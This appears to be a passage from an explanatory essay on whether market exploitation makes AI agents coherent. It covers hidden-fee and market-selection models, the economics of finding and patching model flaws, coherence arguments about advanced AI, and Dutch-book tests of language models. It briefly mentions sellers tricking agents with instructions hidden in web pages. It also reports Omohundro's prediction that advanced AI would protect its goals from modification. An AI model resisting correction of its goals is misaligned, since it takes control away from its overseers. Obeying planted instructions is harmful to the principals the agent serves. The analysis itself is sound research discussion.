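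Lenders compete until they make no profit. The contract they offer has an attractive early repayment option, which the borrower expects to choose, and a slower option, which she chooses when the time comes. For example, suppose that repaying x causes a burden of x²/2 and that β is one half. A borrower who understood herself would borrow 2 and repay 1 at each date, for a net benefit of 2 − ½ − ½ = 1. The overoptimistic borrower takes 3 and expects to clear the whole debt with an early payment of 1.73. When the first payment is due, she just prefers to pay 1 now and 2 later. Her net benefit is 3 − ½ − 2 = ½, half of what the first borrower gets, even though the lender makes no profit.

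Heidhues and colleagues find that any overoptimism a borrower has about her self-control, however slight, leads to the same kind of contract, because the lender sets the two options so that she is exactly indifferent between them when the first payment falls due. Making agents slightly more consistent may therefore not make them even slightly harder to exploit, since a counterparty that knows exactly where an agent's choice switches can set its offer at that point. A seller can find that point by testing a copy of the agent in private, which no lender can do with a borrower.

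They also doubt that firms always return what they take from naive customers. In principle, a bank that expects to earn $50 in hidden fees from each new customer should offer up to $50 to attract one. But that offer would also attract people with no interest in banking, who would open accounts, collect the money and avoid the fees. To keep them away, banks may offer less and keep the difference as profit. Software that opened accounts and avoided fees at little cost would increase this risk, so naive customers, human or artificial, might get back even less.

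### Why nobody corrects a profitable mistake

If a firm is taking advantage of its customers, a rival could tell them so and win their business. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson explain why the rival often stays quiet.

In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests choose a hotel by its room price, without thinking about parking, phone calls or room service. They then spend $20 on these extras, which cost the hotel nothing to supply. Competition therefore pushes the room price down to $80, and Hilton breaks even.

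A rival called Transparent could charge $100 with free extras and warn travellers about Hilton. But a traveller who heeds the warning can book at Hilton for $80 and avoid its paid extras by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, which she counts as $10 worth of trouble. Her total of $90 is less than Transparent's $100, so she has no reason to switch. The warning costs Hilton money and brings Transparent no customers, so neither has a reason to give it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

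The general model has a share α of myopic customers, who ignore the extras unless someone points them out. The rest are sophisticated and expect high prices for anything a firm hides. A customer can avoid the extras by making an effort worth e, and firms can charge at most p̄ for them. Firms hide the price of the extras in equilibrium when

α > e / p̄

In the hotel example, the threshold share of myopic guests is 10/20, or 50%. If 70% of guests are myopic, the room costs $86 and a sophisticated guest pays $96 including $10 for her trouble, so she stays at Hilton. If only 30% are myopic, the room costs $94 and she would pay $104 at Hilton, so Transparent can win her business and hiding the price no longer works.

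AI agents could change both sides of this inequality. A program can read the fine print and arrange a taxi for very little, so e might fall from $10 to $1, and the threshold would fall from 50% to 5%. With 10% of guests still myopic, the room would cost $98 and a guest with a careful agent would pay $99, still less than at Transparent. Careful agents would help sustain hidden fees for everyone else, because the guests they act for gain from the low room price. Since copies of a model tend to overlook the same things, the myopic share could rise or fall sharply when one popular model changes.

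Learning makes hidden fees harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, suppose customers face a fee twelve times and myopic customers pay it three times before they learn to avoid it. The share of myopic customers that guarantees a hidden-fee equilibrium is then four times as high as it would be without learning, because firms earn less from each one. An agent with no memory between purchases might pay all twelve times, in which case the threshold would not rise. Gabaix and Laibson think hidden fees can survive even when people learn, because new customers arrive, old ones forget and firms invent new fees.

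Sellers appear to profit from hiding prices. Laibson cites an experiment with 76 online iPod auctions. Raising the shipping charge by $1 increased the seller's total revenue by $1.13 when the charge appeared only at checkout, and by $0.66 when it appeared at the top of the page. The hotel model shows how a costly mistake can persist in a market with many sellers and free advertising, although a guest who forgets about parking may still be coherent.

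It may persist less easily where a developer sells the agent. Nobody in the hotel example earns money by giving travellers good advice. A developer whose income comes from subscriptions has a reason to teach its agent about parking fees, since a traveller will pay for an agent that saves her $10 a night. A developer that takes a commission from hotels has much less reason to do so.

Incoherent choosers can also lose money without a clever seller. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by looking at one earlier buyer and copying them if they did well. A ticket that pays $10 one time in five is worth $2 on average, but the seller can charge $9 because a winner still comes out $1 ahead and looks like a success. A fifth of these people will happen to look at a winner and buy. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market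 can exploit this habit through speculation in an asset with no value of its own. They use "money pump" broadly, for any harmful trade that such a person will accept. A shopping agent that bought whatever another buyer had praised would follow much the same rule.

### Do choosers who lose money disappear from the market?

The claim that exploitation bankrupts incoherent people is a special case of the market selection hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, traders with wrong beliefs lose money to traders with better ones, and prices end up reflecting the survivors' views.

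In a simple example, two traders, Ann and Ben, bet every day on an event that happens on 60% of days. Ann believes the chance is 60% and Ben believes it is 50%. Each divides all their money between tickets that pay if the event happens and tickets that pay if it doesn't, in proportion to their beliefs. Both pay the same prices, so the prices cancel out when we compare their wealth. Ann's wealth relative to Ben's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 on days when the event happens, and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on days when it doesn't. After 100 days on which it happened 60 times, her relative wealth has grown by a factor of 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. If they began with equal amounts, Ben then has about 12% of their combined money, and after a typical year he has less than 0.1%.

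Ben's beliefs are coherent, since 50% and 50% add up to 100%, but he loses because they are wrong. Market selection therefore favors accuracy directly and coherence only indirectly. Incoherent odds can't all be right, because the true probabilities add up to 100%, but a trader can remove every inconsistency from its odds and still go broke.

Ann wins in this example partly because of how she divides her money. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that among traders who all save by the same rule, those who bet as Ann does, to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, end up with everything, as Sandroni (2000) recounts in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* If nobody bets that way, the most accurate traders needn't come out ahead. Sandroni then let traders decide how much to save and found that among equally patient traders (those with the same discount factor), the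 accurate ones prosper and the market drives out the rest.

The condition about patience matters a great deal. Suppose Ann takes 3% of her money out of the market every day to live on, and Ben takes out nothing. His errors cost him only about 2% a day relative to her, so after a typical year he has about 98% of the money, although his beliefs are still just as wrong. An AI agent's principal decides how much money to withdraw and how much to add. A firm that refills its trading program's account every month can keep a bad program in the market for as long as it can afford to.

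In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended the result to any economy with a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. In such an economy, only patience and beliefs determine which traders survive. Other things being equal, the market favours traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided they haven't ruled out the truth from the start, and it favours those with fewer unknowns to learn about. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after release doesn't learn in this sense. It can learn from losses only if other software records them and includes them in the model's input, or if the developer retrains it.

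Their result requires complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets, selection can fail and tastes can affect who survives. Betting programs on a large exchange trade in a market that is reasonably close to complete, at least for the events the exchange lists, but shopping agents do not. If a shopping agent wrongly believes that expensive cables last longer, better-informed traders can't bet against it. They can only sell it expensive cables, and the principal replaces the lost money from an unrelated salary.

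Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that selection works when there is a limit on the resources people bring to the market, or on how strongly they avoid bets of a given size relative to their wealth. The result doesn't extend much beyond such cases.

Some mistakes even make people richer. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs as if they were information, can come to hold most of the wealth if their mistake leads them to take more risk. Suppose a safe asset returns 2% a year and shares return 7% on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. A cautious investor puts 40% of her money in shares. An equally cautious investor who thinks the variance is half its true value puts in 80%. Long-run growth is approximately the average return minus half the variance, so her money grows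 at about 3.7% a year and his at about 4.7%. He is taking risks he wouldn't accept if he understood them, but over the decades he will probably be richer than she is. A trading program that underestimated risk could similarly attract more customers than a sound one, as long as returns were good.

Where selection works, it might make a market of AI agents less robust. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that when a market selects the single most accurate trader, opposite mistakes can no longer cancel out. If all principals switched to the most accurate model version, every account would share that version's remaining errors.

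Safeguards such as borrowing limits and daily spending caps slow selection down. They make a market less complete by stopping a confident trader from betting as much as she would like. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge whether such restrictions are desirable when people disagree about the facts. If Ben could stake only 1% of his money each day, Ann would need far longer to ruin him. This would protect him and also keep his beliefs in the market longer.

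### The loser is the principal

In all these models, the chooser who makes the mistake also bears the loss. An AI agent's losses fall on its principal, and a copy of the agent has no wealth to lose, so exploitation can't select against an incoherent copy the way it selects against Ben. But the model version can lose market share if enough principals cancel or switch.

That link is weak at several points. The principal has to notice the loss, but the people who traded through Claude in Project Deal mostly couldn't tell when a weaker model had represented them. A principal who does notice then has to blame the model, although the fault might lie in the shopping software or their own instructions, and has to care enough to leave. Someone who uses a model mainly to write code won't drop it just because it overpays for printer ink. A trader in Sandroni's model goes broke from bad bets alone, but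 a version of an AI model can lose money for its principals on every purchase and still gain market share because it is cheap or good at something else.

A rival developer could advertise the flaw but might not win customers by doing so, a problem similar to the curse of debiasing. Instead of switching, a principal who learns that her agent accepts bad swaps can keep it and set a spending cap, which stops most of the loss. The first developer also learns from the advertisement what to patch.

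The developer's share of the loss depends on refunds, legal claims and cancellations. It could be almost nothing, or it could exceed the whole loss if a scandal drives away principals who lost no money. The smaller the share, the less reason the developer has to pay for a patch, even one that would save the principals far more than it costs.

### A worked illustration

To see how these forces combine, suppose a flaw lets a trader gain $0.50 per trade and costs $20,000 to find.

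Among 10,000 people, 3% have the flaw, and each of them stops after losing three times. The trader collects 300 × 3 × $0.50 = $450 and loses $19,550 on the $20,000 search, so a trader who foresaw this would not begin it. Among 10,000 copies of a model, 95% show the flaw, and each makes 20 trades a day without learning. The trader collects 9,500 × 20 × $0.50 = $95,000 a day and recovers the cost of the search in about five hours.

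The two cases differ in how many choosers share the flaw and whether they learn from their losses. With these figures, the failure to learn matters more. If 95% of copies shared the flaw but each stopped after three losses, the trader would collect only $14,250, which is less than the search costs. If only 3% shared it but none ever stopped, he would collect $3,000 a day and break even within a week. Wider sharing mainly shortens that wait, from a week to an afternoon. If automated testing reduced the cost of the search to $400, even the flaw in people would be worth finding.

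Suppose a patch costs the developer $50,000. If the developer bore the whole loss from the flaw, the patch would pay for itself in under 13 hours. If it bore 1%, it would lose $950 a day, and the patch would take about 53 days to pay for itself. Over those 53 days, an unpatched flaw would cost the principals $5 million. The developer's 1% share comes to $28,500 a month, which is what it would lose if about one in seven principals cancelled a $20 monthly subscription.

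A developer that plans to replace the version in 30 days would save only $28,500 by patching, so it would leave the flaw unpatched and the principals would lose $2.85 million. The patch would be worthwhile only if the developer bore at least 1.75% of the loss. The replacement might inherit the flaw, which would give the developer more reason to fix it now.

The time from the first exploited trade to the patch also determines whether anyone looks for flaws:

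| Time until the patch | Trader collects | Trader's profit after the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,958 | −$16,042 |
| 5 hours | $19,792 | −$208 |
| 1 day | $95,000 | $75,000 |
| 1 week | $665,000 | $645,000 |
| 53 days | $5,035,000 | $5,015,000 |

If traders knew that a developer patched flaws within an hour, they would not search for them. The developer's principals would be safe, but undiscovered flaws would stay in the model. Exploitation pressure is therefore weak when patches are very fast, because few losses occur, and when the developer never responds, because losses lead to no repair. It is strongest in between, when traders have time to profit and the developer still reacts. A developer that pays for its own search can find flaws before its principals lose money, but the market then contributes little to the repair.

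The effect of rival exploiters depends on how they compete. Suppose five traders each pay $20,000 to find the same flaw. They might split the same trades. They might undercut each other, as in Laibson and Yariv's theory, until each trade earns only $0.05. Or each might find 20 new trades a day with every flawed copy.

| Exploiters | Principals lose per day | Each exploiter recovers the search cost in | Developer bearing 1% recoups the patch in |
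|---|---|---|---|
| One | $95,000 | 5 hours | 53 days |
| Five, dividing the same trades | $95,000 | 25 hours | 53 days |
| Five, undercutting to $0.05 | $9,500 | 10.5 days | 526 days |
| Five, each adding new trades | $475,000 | 5 hours | 10.5 days |

When rivals undercut each other, the principals lose much less, so the developer has almost no reason to patch and the agents, like Naif, stay as incoherent as they were. When rivals bring new trades, losses multiply and the patch pays for itself five times sooner. When rivals divide the trades, nothing changes for the developer, but fewer traders will find it worthwhile to enter. If the developer patches after one day, the $95,000 available covers the search costs of four traders. If a fifth entered, all five would lose money.

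The principal has a cheaper option than any of these. A rule that stops an agent from trading with a counterparty after three losing trades would cut the trader's total takings to $14,250, less than he paid to find the flaw. The agent would need some way to recognise a losing trade, and a trader could try to evade the rule by returning under another name. But where the rule worked, it would make exploitation unprofitable without making the agent's choices more coherent, and the developer would lose its main financial reason to make them so.

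## Arguments about whether advanced AI would have to avoid exploitation

Years before AI agents could buy anything, some AI researchers argued that a capable enough agent would end up coherent, because incoherence wastes resources and somebody would eventually fix it. They were mostly thinking of future systems at least as capable as people. Their arguments are also relevant to today's agents, because several depend on whether anyone would actually exploit a flaw, not just whether someone could.

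### From sure losses to expected utility

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) described tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers counteracted them. He argued that a system able to improve itself would tend to clarify its goals, represent them as a utility function and act roughly as economists assume rational agents do. He also expected almost all such systems to protect their utility functions from modification, which is partly why the argument interests people who worry about AI safety.

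The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case through examples in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 1 orange and 5 apples, 3 fewer apples than she started with. In another example, a hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as he can. A $100,000 dialysis machine would save three people, and a $1,000,000 transplant would save one. If he chooses the transplant over the machine, he saves two fewer people and spends $900,000 more.

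Those lives were lost without anyone having to discover a flaw in the administrator. Exploitation pressure arises only when an agent loses something to others, but this kind of waste also gives people a reason to make an agent more coherent, even if no trader ever exploits it.

Yudkowsky claims that if no set of consistent relative values fits an agent's choices, the agent could have had more of something it wanted without giving up anything else. For choices with uncertain results, he extends this to expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose an orange is worth 2 apples to you and a plum is worth half an apple. Someone offers to take one apple and flip a coin, giving you an orange for heads and three plums for tails. The offer is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, which is more than the one apple you would give up, so you should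 accept.

The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If an agent does not choose as if it were maximizing expected utility, someone can offer it a series of choices that leads to a sure loss.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not be open to such losses.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility.
4. Knowing this helps us predict what it will do.

"As if" means that the agent needn't calculate any utilities, as long as its choices match those of an agent that did. The first premise is about how a trader could exploit the agent. The second is a prediction that will come true only if somebody has a reason to remove the flaw. Philosophers and AI researchers have disputed both premises and whether the conclusion would help us predict anything.

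### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Developers work hard to make AI systems competent. They keep the versions that do well and increasingly use AI to improve the next version. If being exploitable makes a system worse at its job, this process should make systems less exploitable. But it would remove every such flaw only if each one were worth the effort of removing.

Successful organizations seem to survive despite flaws of this sort. Suppose three company directors vote on plans X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two directors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board's majority preferences form a cycle, like those of the dean's job candidate. Companies under fierce competition still let their boards decide by majority vote. Presumably rivals seldom manage to exploit such cycles, or the advantages of voting outweigh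 the losses.

The benefit of removing a flaw in an agent's preferences depends on how likely someone is to exploit it. An exploiter must know about the preferences, want to take advantage of them and be in a position to do so. If an agent has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone who can get hold of the mineral can money-pump the agent. Coherence also doesn't protect against fraud, threats or better-informed traders, so an exploiter who finds no cycle can try other methods.

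There are costs on the other side:

- **Effort.** A developer could spend the same effort on something more useful. Teaching a trading program more about the companies it invests in might save more money than removing its preference cycles.
- **Computation.** Maximizing expected utility over a detailed description of the world takes more computation than any machine could do. An agent can use a cruder description or an approximation, but then some inconsistency may remain.
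- **Conflicting goals.** An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might help to train its successor. To make the successor coherent, it would have to drop one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which by the original's standards is paying for something worse.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but argues that if a powerful AI still makes circular choices, people may be unable to detect them, so it will look coherent to them. This is less reassuring when the AI is dealing with another AI, which may be able to detect those choices.

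More capable agents may not be more coherent. Some researchers have found that many animals come closer than people do to satisfying the conditions of expected utility theory. This may be because more intelligent creatures make finer distinctions, which gives their preferences more ways to conflict. The comparison is only suggestive, since an animal's choices in an experiment are much simpler than a person's choices in a shop.

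The four differences between AI agents and people mostly affect how likely real exploitation is. Large-scale testing, shared flaws and AI counterparties all make it easier to find a flaw or profit from it, and a trader can examine the model if its developer has published it. So the objection that exploitation is merely hypothetical is weaker for a widely used shopping agent than for a single AI system whose preferences nobody else knows.

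Patches make it easier to respond to exploitation, but a developer may just block the known trick, which takes less work than making the agent coherent. A seller who can trick an agent with instructions hidden in a web page also has little reason to look for a cycle in its preferences.

A more modest version of the second premise is easier to defend. Developers will probably make agents more coherent in the situations they meet often, especially where somebody is likely to exploit them, and leave inconsistencies elsewhere. An agent might then have very consistent preferences about groceries but still be easy to exploit in trades of rare minerals.

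### Does avoiding a sure loss require maximizing expected utility?

Suppose that an AI did avoid every sure loss. It would follow that the AI maximizes expected utility only if all other patterns of choice allow such losses. According to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
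- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

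Supporting the first premise would require a money pump for every condition, and nobody has found one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, another to avoid a 1% chance, another to avoid a 0.1% chance, and so on without end. Each penny buys something the agent wants, so the agent faces no sure loss, even though its behaviour looks strange. A swindler could offer to prevent the outcome for £100, but the agent might well conclude that the swindler is lying or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

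This gap in the argument may not matter much, because mathematicians can model choice without assuming continuity. A more serious problem is that none of the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI usually cite for the first premise establishes it.

| Result | What it establishes | Does it connect incoherent preferences to a sure loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet the four conditions | No |
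| Savage | A similar result in which the probabilities come from the agent's preferences | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another set of conditions under which preferences fit expected utility | No |
| Dutch book | Odds that break the laws of probability allow a sure loss | No, it covers beliefs only |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | No |
| Complete class | A policy avoids being worse than another in some circumstances and better in none exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | Only if the preferences are already complete and transitive |

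### Incomplete preferences

Completeness is harder to justify than it looks. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever one you add a dollar to. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may have no preference, even if you add a dollar to the egg. No single utility function can represent this preferential gap, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the person would prefer the egg with the extra dollar.

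A shopping agent could easily have such gaps. Suppose its principal wants a laptop with a long battery life and a good screen but hasn't said how much of one to give up for the other. The agent has a laptop with a better battery, and a trader offers to swap it for one with a better screen. The agent has no preference between the two, even if one of them costs $10 more, and it accepts. The trader then offers to swap back for a $10 fee. The agent still has no preference, so it might accept and end up with its original laptop and $10 less.

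But the agent could equally well have refused, whereas the job candidate preferred each of the dean's swaps. The agent can avoid the loss by following a rule never to take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having the battery laptop after paying $10 is worse than having it for free, which the agent gave up earlier, so it refuses the second swap and keeps the screen laptop.

If the agent's preferences are transitive, this rule doesn't make it act against them. Refusing the second swap would go against its preferences only if it preferred the battery laptop with the $10 fee to the screen laptop. But it prefers the battery laptop without the fee to the same laptop with it, so by transitivity it would have preferred the battery laptop to the screen laptop from the start, which it didn't.

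The objection here is about whether exploitation is possible. A trader can't use the gap to force a sure loss on an agent that follows the rule, however much the trader knows about the agent's preferences and however many copies of the agent there are. So the four differences don't weaken the objection in principle. In practice, the agent needs a memory to follow the rule. An agent that handled each swap in a new session wouldn't know that it had given up the battery laptop, and the trader could collect $10 again and again.

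Gustafsson argues that the rule is irrational because a rational agent should consider only the options it can still reach. Even if he is right, an AI could still follow the rule, since a developer can give it a record of its past trades and tell it to use it. His money pumps for transitivity and independence also assume completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps may be able to avoid those too.

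### Replies about memory and future trades

Some of the replies concern terminology. Critics point out that coherence theorems do exist, and that it is easy to prove that an agent with circular preferences can lose money. But an agent without circular preferences can still have gaps in its preferences, so this proof doesn't show that avoiding such losses requires maximizing expected utility.

A more substantial reply is that when the agent has no preference between two options, a trader can get it to swap either one for the other, whichever suits the money pump. This works on an agent that accepts every such swap. But an agent with no preference is equally free to refuse, and under the rule it refuses exactly when accepting would complete the pump.

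Others reply that an agent that sticks to its past choices will look as if its preferences were complete. This is partly right, because each choice limits later ones, and after enough of them the agent might behave just like an expected utility maximizer, though that could take a very long time. For example, the agent that gave up the battery laptop must refuse to pay for its return, but it can still swap back for free, and its choice doesn't limit what it can do with phones or printers.

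The rule also needs a correction for gambles. Suppose an agent turns down a good laptop for a lottery ticket that it reasonably prefers, and the ticket wins nothing. If someone then offers it the laptop for $10, the rule would foolishly make it refuse because the laptop was free before. The rule should apply only if the agent has learned nothing new about the results of its choices since then.

Whether an agent can be exploited also depends on whether it knows what trades are coming. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, so it prefers neither. This violates transitivity, which would require it to prefer A to C. If it is offered a free choice between A and C and doesn't know about the later trades, it might take C. A trader then charges it a penny to swap C for B and another penny to swap B for A. The agent has paid 2 cents for A, which it could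 have had for free.

If the agent had known about all three offers, it could have reasoned backwards. Taking C would eventually leave it with A and 2 cents less, so it should take A immediately. An agent that doesn't know about the later offers doesn't have this reason to take A. It can still avoid the loss by refusing to pay for B, since B is worse than the A it turned down. But it would then be refusing something it prefers to what it has, even after paying the penny.

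So when future trades are unknown, the threat of a sure loss gives an agent a reason to have transitive preferences, but much less reason to have complete ones. The agent with the laptops can avoid the loss without complete preferences if it remembers what it gave up and is free to keep what it has. Real shopping agents seldom know what a seller will offer next. If exploitation makes them more coherent, it will probably remove cyclic preferences before it makes their preferences complete.

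Even an agent with complete preferences can end up with less than it could have had if its forecast is wrong. It might turn down a good offer because it expects a better one, and then find that only worse offers remain.

### Does coherence predict behaviour?

Even if advanced AI did maximize expected utility, we might not be able to infer anything from that about how it would behave. An agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get its apple back. A utility function can still fit these choices, even though the agent looks like the victim of a money pump. Perhaps it wants a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two.

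Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses a version of this objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. If every possible behaviour fits some utility function, learning that an AI has one doesn't rule out any behaviour. For example, a creature that only twitches on the ground is maximizing expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Similarly, an airline hasn't exploited a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because he wanted to visit Paris.

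This objection doesn't depend on how many exploiters there are. Answering it requires an assumption about what the AI wants, such as that it cares about fruit and money but not the time of day. It is hard to know what a superintelligent system that nobody has built yet would want, but for a shopping agent, the principal can supply the answer. If the principal wants a laptop and as much money left over as possible, then an agent that pays $10 to get the same laptop back has lost the principal $10, even if one could invent a utility function that made the payment worthwhile.

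Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks this objection proves less than people suppose, because coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She also distinguishes between an agent that happens to look coherent and one whose internal preferences agree with each other. For example, two couples may be sitting in parked cars, one because they are happy there and the other because they can't agree where to go. They look the same now, but the couple who disagree will probably settle the argument and drive off.

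One of her examples involves an assistant similar to the agents now on sale. The assistant offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant might just like agreeing to things. But if it wants a good membership and also wants to save money, and weighs these goals differently in each comparison, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards.

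Grace describes three ways such losses could lead to more coherent agents. An agent could reform its own preferences, the people or processes that create agents could make them more coherent, or coherent agents could outcompete the others. Exploitation pressure works in closely matching ways, through learning, repair and loss of market share. She expects these changes to make agents pursue their goals more effectively, because an agent that stops working against itself wastes less. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on 12 than to start valuing twitching.

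She focuses on the agent reforming itself, which is the least likely of the three for an agent that keeps no record of its losses. Its user is more likely to act. Grace notes that if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better, even if the AI's own preferences are perfectly consistent. You then have a reason to change the AI, or you could set a $13 limit on what it pays for red balls.

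The force that Grace describes operates only when somebody notices losses, cares about them and can do something about them. An exploiter would add to those losses, but the gym assistant wastes money even without one. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. Humans, as she points out, have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, although engineers have sometimes built in decades what evolution took far longer to produce. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) is similarly cautious, concluding that there is some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent but no guarantee that it will.

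### Could a next-word predictor ever be coherent?

Another argument is that language models are inevitably exploitable. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the probability that a word comes next in a text is different from the probability that something will happen in the world.

Suppose a text begins "The coin will land on", and a model gives "heads" a probability of 50%, "tails" 40%, and other words such as "its" the remaining 10%. These could be excellent predictions about what people write. But if someone used them as betting odds, a bookmaker could buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 50 cents and one that pays $1 on tails for 40 cents, and collect $1 however the coin landed. Preferences based on such predictions could be inconsistent in a similar way. Habits of speech partly determine how often people write that they would choose tea over coffee, coffee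 over juice, or juice over tea, so the three answers need not fit into one ranking.

One response is to rescale the numbers so that they add up to 100%. That gives about 56% for heads and 44% for tails, which is coherent but wrong for a fair coin. The bookmaker could no longer be sure of a profit but could still expect to make money over many bets.

A better response is that an agent needn't bet at the probabilities it assigns to words. It can work through the problem in writing and state that the chance is 50%, or use a separate program to check that its odds add up. The bookmaker can trade only against the odds the agent actually quotes. The argument gives a reason to expect incoherence in a bare next-word predictor, but it doesn't show that every agent built around one will offer someone a profitable trade. Whether the training objective causes the incoherence is partly an empirical question.

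## Tests of how coherent current models are

Researchers can measure a model's incoherence without knowing what causes it. To test beliefs, they ask the model for the probabilities of related events, treat its answers as betting odds and calculate how much a bettor could win regardless of the outcome. To test preferences, they offer the model many pairs of options and look for contradictions in its choices. Researchers have found incoherence in current models with both kinds of test, but all the bets and purchases were hypothetical.

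### Betting against a model's forecasts

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models on forecasts of stock returns. They picked 100 stock-days (one company's shares on one trading day) from August to December 2025. For each, they gave the model the previous 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of one. They divided the next day's return into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and above 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as a return between −1 and 1. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, much as if the questions had come from different users.

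To score the answers, Andrews and Sarkar imagined a bettor who could buy or sell tickets at the model's probabilities. A ticket on event i costs pᵢ, the probability that the model stated, and pays 1 if the event happens. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, which is negative for a ticket sold, and the sizes of the stakes can add up to at most 1. The arbitrage profit is then

max over b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

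where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The part in brackets is the bettor's gain in the worst outcome, and the bettor picks the stakes that make it as large as possible. A computer can find them with linear programming, a standard method for getting the best value of a linear formula under linear limits.

The profit is zero if the probabilities are coherent. Otherwise, it measures how incoherent they are. It equals the smallest number x such that changing each stated probability by at most x could make the whole set coherent.

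In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the narrow tickets pays what the bettor owes on the wide one. Otherwise, none of the tickets pays. Either way, the bettor keeps about 0.011 per unit staked.

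These probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the model was given 60 past returns. It probably counted how many fell in each range and got one of the counts wrong, since 24 and 23 make 47, not 49. If so, the error came from bad arithmetic and had little to do with how often one word follows another in text.

The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. Rounding to four decimal places could explain at most 0.00005, but the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.1994. On tickets with a total face value of $100, a bettor would be guaranteed about 21 cents against GPT-OSS-120B and about $20 against Mistral Small 3.2.

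The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who was certain that every share would rise by 150% tomorrow would be coherent and almost always wrong.

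The hundredfold range in coherence may partly reflect how the models were set up. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default setting for reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. Some models may therefore have worked through the questions more thoroughly than others.

### A repeatable flaw

A trader can profit more from an inconsistency that happens every time than from a random error, and some of the human preference reversals may have been random errors. To check for this, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, with a setting that allowed its answers to vary. All five answers were identical in 95% of cases, so averaging them made the forecasts only a little more coherent. Most of this model's incoherence therefore can't be random error.

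A trader who worked out the model's odds in private could expect the same odds again if the agent received the same question in the same words. But small changes in wording had large effects. In one experiment, Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes increased the arbitrage profit, and irrelevant details could increase it by a factor of ten. The largest increases came from a note saying that the person felt optimistic and one in which the person guessed a probability of 70% but admitted to knowing little about forecasting.

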